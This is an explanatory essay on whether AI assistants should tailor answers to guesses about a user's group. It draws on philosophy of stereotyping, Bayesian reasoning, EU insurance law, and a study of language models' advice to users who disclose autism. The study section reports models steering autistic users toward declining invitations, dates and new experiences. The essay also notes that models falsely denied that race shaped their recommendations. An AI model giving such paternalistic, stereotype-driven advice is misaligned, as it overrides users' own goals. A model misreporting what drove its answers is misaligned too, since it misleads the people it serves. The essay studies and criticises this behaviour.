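The first two steps reduced the gaps between identities by 77 percent on average. An instruction to ignore the user's identity was less reliable. It reduced the gaps on some tests but increased them by 32 percent on a test of whether models refuse harmful requests.

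The method works better for questions with a fixed answer than for the 68-year-old's request about moving her photos. The files move the same way at any age, so step 2 would delete her age and produce correct instructions. But the length of those instructions, three lines or twelve, is partly a matter of presentation. If step 3 adapted the explanation to "a 68-year-old", it would bring back the guess about older people and computers, even with every fact in the answer correct.

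## Whether an accurate guess about a user can still be unfair

Even if an assistant uses the right group average, gives it the right weight and improves its answers for every group, a 68-year-old user might still object to getting the answer for 68-year-olds. Her objection would not be about accuracy. Philosophers often explain it by saying that others owe it to her to treat her as an individual, but they disagree about what this duty requires and whether an accurate guess can ever violate it.

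### The argument from individuality

*Differences That Make a Difference*, an article on computational profiling, describes a well-qualified young woman who has never considered leaving a job to raise children. An employer might still turn her down because women leave more often on average. "Don't judge me by my group", she may reply. Her complaint rests on an argument with two premises:

1. People have a right to treatment as individuals.
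2. Anyone who acts on a group average withholds that treatment.
3. Therefore, acting on a group average wrongs the person, even if the average is accurate.

A guess can be unfair even when it turns out to be right. If the woman took the job and left after two years, the employer would have predicted correctly, but he would still have judged her by her group.

Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, tests this argument on a 1965 protest. The managers of Dewey's, a lunch counter in Philadelphia, told employees not to serve troublemakers, and the employees took this to mean anyone who looked gay. The Janus Society, an early gay rights group, handed out leaflets asking for concern with "the worth of an individual" and how that person behaved. Beeghly supposes that the gay customers really were rowdier on average. The complaint would still stand, because the staff could have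 thrown out only those who misbehaved.

### The objection that every prediction generalizes

The second premise is too broad because it would make harmless judgments wrong. In another of Beeghly's examples, a five-year-old who has lost her mother in a grocery store walks up to someone in a uniform and expects help. She does nothing wrong by judging a stranger by apparent group membership. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer doubts that relying on statistically sound generalizations is wrong in itself. Blum cites Schauer's example of a rule that makes pilots retire at 60, which can be sensible even though some older pilots fly as well as younger ones.

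Using only evidence about the person still requires generalizing. If a user has wanted short answers on nine evenings, an assistant expects her to want one on the tenth because people's preferences tend to persist. But she may get stuck that evening and want a longer answer. An employer who trusts a good reference likewise assumes that people with good references tend to work well. Schauer and the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen conclude that treating people as individuals cannot mean avoiding generalizations.

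Lippert-Rasmussen instead defines treating someone as an individual as taking account of all relevant information that is reasonably available, whether statistical or not. Under this definition, an assistant could use a user's age as long as it also used her messages. This is close to the updating rule. It also makes unfairness a kind of carelessness with evidence, so a guess based on all the available evidence would always treat the user as an individual.

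Beeghly objects that this definition does not explain why the carelessness is morally wrong. A woman who ignores available information about a cup in her cupboard fails to treat the cup as an individual, but she does not wrong the cup. Something about people must make ignoring evidence about them different.

### Giving weight to a person's choices

The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson's explanation is that people shape their own lives. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, bases the requirement on respect for autonomy and accepts that people may generalize. In a later version, which Beeghly quotes, he sets two conditions for judging someone as an individual:

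- **Character condition:** The judgment gives reasonable weight to evidence of how the person has used their autonomy to shape their life, where this evidence is relevant and reasonably available.
- **Agency condition:** A judgment about the person's choices does not disparage their capacity to make those choices.

*Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (Eidelson, 2020) compares ignoring a person's choices to judging a work of art while disregarding everything the artist did to the raw materials. In one example, an employer rejects a job applicant for a criminal record despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation. The applicant can object that the employer ignored what he had made of himself.

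Suppose a 68-year-old user has mentioned that she spent thirty years running databases, and the assistant still gives her twelve steps for moving her photos because of her age. On Eidelson's account, this violates the character condition because the assistant relies on her age, which she did not choose, and disregards her career, which she did. The violation remains even if she is tired that evening and happens to want twelve steps, so an accurate guess can still be unfair. If the assistant knows only her age, however, using it violates neither condition.

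The best prediction can also conflict with respect for a person's decision. Suppose 60 percent of people who quit smoking start again within a year (an invented figure). A user who has just quit asks for help with next year's budget. If the assistant included cigarettes, it would be making the likelier guess, but it would also be planning for her to fail at something she had decided to do. Eidelson's conditions explain what is wrong with this budget better than a rule to use all available information, which would favour including the cigarettes.

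The agency condition allows predictions about people's choices. Beeghly distinguishes between expecting a woman to pick up a baby because women supposedly cannot help loving babies and expecting it because many women do love them. The second expectation recognizes that she might choose not to.

Eidelson also argues that respect can require attention to a group attribute. Race affects which options people have, so an evaluator who ignores it may misjudge an applicant's character from their choices. An assistant helping with a job application might likewise underestimate a woman who started university at 35 if it did not know that her country had previously barred women from studying.

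An assistant may have no attitude toward its users, which makes it harder to call its answers disrespectful. But Eidelson gives the example of a child who raises her middle finger at a stranger on the subway without knowing what it means. The gesture is disrespectful by convention, even though she intends nothing by it. Answering a 68-year-old in baby talk could be disrespectful in the same way. Eidelson holds that people who understand such a convention and disregard the harm it causes show real disrespect, so the fault would lie with developers who knew how older users would take the answer.

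Beeghly's main objection to Eidelson concerns a bigot who rides past the Dewey's protest on a bus and thinks of the protesters as degenerates. He knows nothing about their lives and cannot get off to find out, so he satisfies the character condition. He may also satisfy the agency condition, because he thinks they freely chose to act badly. Yet he clearly wrongs them. The example shows that Eidelson's conditions do not cover some wrongful stereotyping, but they could still be right about the database administrator, because the bigot's belief is false and her case involves ignored evidence.

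### Other accounts of the wrong

Blum believes stereotypes make people distance themselves morally from a group and overlook the differences within it. Even a flattering stereotype can do this. For example, the belief that members of a group are good students may suggest that they are boring. Blum counts only false or misleading generalizations as stereotypes, so these criticisms do not directly apply to accurate ones.

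In a footnote on accurate generalizations, he notes that Latino students had the highest dropout rate of any major ethnic group in the United States when he wrote. He thinks this does not entitle a teacher to treat a particular Latino student as likely to drop out, but it may justify watching more closely for signs of trouble and stepping in earlier. An assistant could use age in the same way. It could give the 68-year-old the three-line answer and offer more detail at the first sign that she is stuck, which would make help easier to get without assuming from her age what she can understand.

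In a post about her book *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?*, Beeghly (2025) argues that wrongful stereotyping involves clusters of wrongs that occur together and expose groups to violence and marginalization. She thinks no single wrong explains every case, and her book covers harm, disrespect, prejudice and lost freedom, among other wrongs. On this view, failing to treat someone as an individual is sometimes part of the problem, but it always depends on a deeper wrong, such as disrespect.

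Puddifoot criticizes this pluralism for giving people no way to settle disagreements. If two people disagree about whether a remark is disrespectful, or whether its benefits outweigh the disrespect, they cannot work out who is right from a list of possible wrongs. Appealing to the experience of people who have faced stereotyping may not help either, because those people can disagree with each other.

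### Whether higher stakes demand stronger evidence

Some philosophers think that moral stakes affect how much evidence a belief needs, a view called moral encroachment. At a party where most of the Black people are waiters, a guest might conclude that a particular Black man is a waiter. If he is another guest, the mistake insults him, whereas mistaking a red car for a taxi insults nobody. Rima Basu argues that people can wrong each other by what they believe, and that beliefs that risk doing so need more evidence. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger distinguishes between thinking something likely and accepting it, which means treating it as settled. The guest may be entitled to think that the man is probably a waiter, but not to treat this as settled by handing him an empty glass.

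Critics such as Georgi Gardiner reply that only evidence determines whether a belief is justified. They point out that many offensive beliefs are poorly supported anyway, and that moral harms can affect what someone should do without affecting what they should believe. For example, the guest could believe that the man is probably a waiter and still not hand him the glass.

Ordinary decision theory supports the critics at least this far. Suppose that acting on a guess brings a benefit *b* if it is right and a cost *c* if it is wrong, compared with giving a general answer. If *p* is the probability that the guess is right, acting on it is worthwhile when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, or when

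*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

Higher stakes mean an assistant must be surer of a guess before acting on it, but they don't make the guess any more or less likely to be right. If a film suggestion would do as much harm when wrong as good when right, the assistant needs to be more than 50 percent sure. If leaving medicine off a list of careers would do 19 times as much harm when wrong as good when right, it needs to be more than 95 percent sure.

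Both sides would therefore object to the assistant leaving out medicine based on a guess that is 70 percent likely to be right. They differ about guesses that never affect an answer, such as a saved note that a user is probably lonely. Gardiner's side has no reason to object to the note if the evidence supports it. On Basu's view, the note could still wrong the user, but only if a line in an assistant's memory counts as a belief.

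### Condemning a judgment that one also makes

People's moral reactions to group-based judgments don't reliably show whether those judgments are wrong. In *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018) told 199 people that a man and a woman had each performed surgery. Asked which was more likely to be a doctor, 93 percent said the two were equally likely. They then rated a person's statement that the man was more likely. It averaged 2.28 on scales from 1 to 7 for how fair, just, accurate and intelligent it was.

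The criticized answer follows from Bayes' rule if some nurses also perform minor surgery. Suppose one of the two is a doctor and the other a nurse, with a 70 percent chance that the man is the doctor, and doctors are five times as likely as nurses to perform surgery (both figures are invented). If the man performs surgery, the odds that he is the doctor rise from 70:30 to 350:30, a probability of about 92 percent. If the woman does, her odds rise from 30:70 to 150:70, a probability of about 68 percent. The gap would nearly disappear if nurses almost never performed surgery.

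The disapproval also cost the speaker money. Participants in another experiment received 30 cents and could share it with the person whose judgment they had read. They gave an average of 4 cents to someone who had favoured the man and 10 cents to someone who had called the two equally likely. In a further study, participants gave up some of their own money to punish someone who had favoured the man.

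Yet people made the same judgment when Cao and colleagues asked for probabilities. Among 896 participants, those who learned that the man had performed surgery put his chance of being the doctor at 86 percent on average, and those who learned that the woman had done so put hers at 78 percent. Another 348 people estimated the chance that someone who had talked to air traffic control was the pilot, averaging 90 percent for a man and 68 percent for a woman. They then rated the speaker in the surgery example below the midpoint, at 3.29. Even those who rated the speaker most harshly had given the man a higher chance of being the pilot than the woman.

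Cao and colleagues suggest another explanation for this apparent hypocrisy. Both a sexist and a statistician could say that the man is more likely to be the doctor, and participants may have thought the speaker was more likely to be a sexist. In that case, they were using a base rate to judge the speaker too. The reaction also depended on the occupation. When the question was about butchers, firefighters or construction workers, at least a third of participants agreed that the man was more likely to have the job, and their ratings of the speaker were close to neutral. Under a general principle against judging people by their group, all of these judgments would be equally wrong.

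An assistant that told a user "you are probably not the doctor" might provoke the same anger. If it instead silently wrote its answer for a nurse, she might never notice. Users will therefore tend to complain about the assumptions an assistant states openly, which may not be the most harmful ones.

### Equality before accuracy in insurance

The law sometimes forbids a group-based prediction even when it is accurate. In *Treatment as an Individual and the Priority of Persons Over Groups*, Shin (2016) finds a rule in US antidiscrimination law against inferring things about people from their membership in protected groups, and traces it to respect for individual autonomy. Eidelson thinks respect for individuality cannot support such a broad rule, because someone can consider both a person's race and their choices.

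The clearest case in the European Union concerns insurance. Women live longer than men on average, and young women have fewer serious car accidents than young men. Insurers used these differences to set premiums. A 2004 directive banned premiums based on sex, but let member states exempt insurers who had accurate statistics showing that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the exemption in 2011, effective December 2012, after a challenge begun by the Belgian consumer group Test-Achats.

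The Court reasoned that the directive aimed at equal treatment and was based on the premise that men and women are in comparable situations, so an exemption with no time limit worked against that aim. It did not find the statistics wrong. The ruling did not ban all use of group averages, and insurers could still use age.

Charging men and women the same premium makes one group pay more. Suppose insuring a young man's car costs €600 a year and a young woman's €400, and there are equal numbers of each. A single premium of €500 saves each man €100 and costs each woman €100. This transfer can be justified if people should not have to pay for a risk that comes with their sex, since a careful young man would otherwise pay for other young men's accidents.

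Most of an assistant's answers involve no such transfer. If it gives a pregnant user different advice about a medicine, nobody else gets worse advice, and giving her the standard advice would harm her without helping anyone. The insurance case is more relevant when an answer affects how people share money or opportunities. For example, if an assistant suggests that women ask for lower salaries because women earn less on average, it could accurately predict what they will get and still help keep their pay low.

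### Advice to users who say they are autistic

Social advice falls between these cases, because an assistant's guess can protect one user and restrict another. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, tested how six language models changed their advice when users mentioned autism. They started from 12 documented stereotypes, such as the belief that autistic people are introverted or uninterested in romance, and wrote a dilemma for each. In one, a user who feels drained after work asks whether to join colleagues for drinks. The models then generated variations to make 120 scenarios per stereotype.

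Each model chose between two options ten times per scenario in each condition. The user either said nothing about autism, said they were autistic, claimed the stereotypical trait, or claimed its opposite. This produced 345,000 answers. The openly stated traits let the researchers check whether a scenario was sensitive to the stereotype before they tested the effect of disclosing autism.

Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining social invitations 15.5 percent of the time when users did not mention autism and 74.4 percent when they did. Wohn and colleagues measured such changes by dividing the difference between the two rates by the larger one, which gives 0.79 here. The table shows the largest change for the four stereotypes that affected most of the models.

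| Decision | Advice that became more common | Largest change | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social invitation | Decline | 0.79 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Something familiar or something new | Choose the familiar | 0.73 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Going on a date | Stay home | 0.40 | Llama 4 Scout |
| Confronting someone | Let it go | 0.20 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

For invitations, the other five models had changes of 0.41 to 0.53. Petrova (2026) reports in *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious, stereotypical advice* that one model advised against romance nearly 70 percent of the time in dating scenarios after the user mentioned autism. Mentioning autism had little effect in scenarios about honesty, meanness or low intelligence. It significantly changed the advice in half of all combinations of model and stereotype.

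Across scenarios, the effect of stating a stereotypical trait correlated only weakly with the effect of mentioning autism, averaging 0.01 to 0.33 depending on the model. The correlation would have been higher if the models had simply treated "autistic" as another word for the stereotypical traits. For dating and confrontation, something other than the tested stereotype seems to have made the advice more cautious.

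Wohn and colleagues measured how much the advice changed but not whether the more cautious advice suited autistic people better, so its accuracy is also unclear. Even if declining were the better choice for most autistic users in these situations, it would be the wrong advice for the rest. The experiment required a choice between two options, which ruled out better responses, such as suggesting that the user go for an hour or asking what they hoped to get from the evening. The prompts were artificial, and the models are now old.

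This advice does not clearly violate Eidelson's character condition, because the users had revealed little about how they had shaped their lives. But someone who asks whether to go on a date is still deciding what to do, and may want to become more confident at dating. Advice based mainly on the diagnosis prioritizes a typical autistic person's comfort over this person's own goals.

Wohn, who is autistic, also interviewed 11 autistic adults about the results. One participant was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out, while another thought the advice made some sense. One valued caution because it might prevent burnout, but another objected, "It's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." In Petrova's article, the study's senior researcher, Eugenia Rho, says of this disagreement, "One user's bias could be another user's personalization." Some participants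 found the cautious advice helpful in one situation and patronizing in another.

Puddifoot worries about this kind of disagreement. The autistic participants disagreed about whether the advice was wrong, and 11 interviews cannot show how common each view is. Most would still tell an assistant about their autism when asking for social advice, so ignoring it would not satisfy them either. Their disagreement is a reason to let each user decide how much the diagnosis should count.

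### From a film suggestion to health or career advice

A wrong film suggestion wastes a few seconds of a user's time, or an evening at worst. If an assistant suggests romantic comedies because a user is a woman, she can see what it has done and ask for thrillers. Wrong advice about a career or an illness can set a user back years, and some of the harm is hard to reverse. Someone who turns down a university place may not get another offer, and a treatable condition may get worse while a patient waits. In these cases the assistant should be much more confident in a guess before acting on it, and it is worth asking questions that would be a nuisance before a film suggestion.

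Users can correct an assumption only if they notice it. A list of ten romantic comedies makes the assumption obvious, but a list of eight careers gives no sign that the assistant left out surgery because of the user's age. Asking the assistant may not help, since models have wrongly answered that race did not affect their recommendations. One of the autistic participants proposed asking the same question with and without mentioning autism and comparing the answers. This works better, as long as the assistant has not saved the diagnosis.

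Explanations can make an assumption easier to see, but also easier to accept. Several participants thought the charts of the models' choices showed bias, then became more favourable after reading the models' reasons. One had expected condescending reasoning and was surprised to find concern for the autistic person's comfort. Even with a considerate explanation, the same model still advised most autistic users to stay home.

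Wohn and colleagues suggest a control, such as a slider, that would let users choose between advice that favours comfort and advice that encourages them to try new things. They also suggest showing how often a model would give each recommendation. They acknowledge that someone seeking advice may not know which kind they need, and that detailed settings take effort. More simply, the assistant could state its assumption in the answer, for example, "I've assumed you'd find a loud bar tiring. If not, I'd go."

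Small effects can also add up for one person. A user who gets 50 invitations a year like those in the study, and always follows Claude 3.5 Haiku's advice, would decline about 37 if she had mentioned autism and about 8 if she had not. Declining one more invitation matters little, but she could lose friends by declining 29 more a year. An assistant with memory might then record that she prefers to stay in, treating the result of its own advice as evidence about her.

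A widely used assistant also applies the same guess to many people, giving similar advice to everyone who mentions the same diagnosis. A cautious aunt advises only a few relatives, who can ask a bolder friend. Users who ask a second assistant may not get a different opinion, since all six models in the autism study became more likely to recommend declining an invitation.
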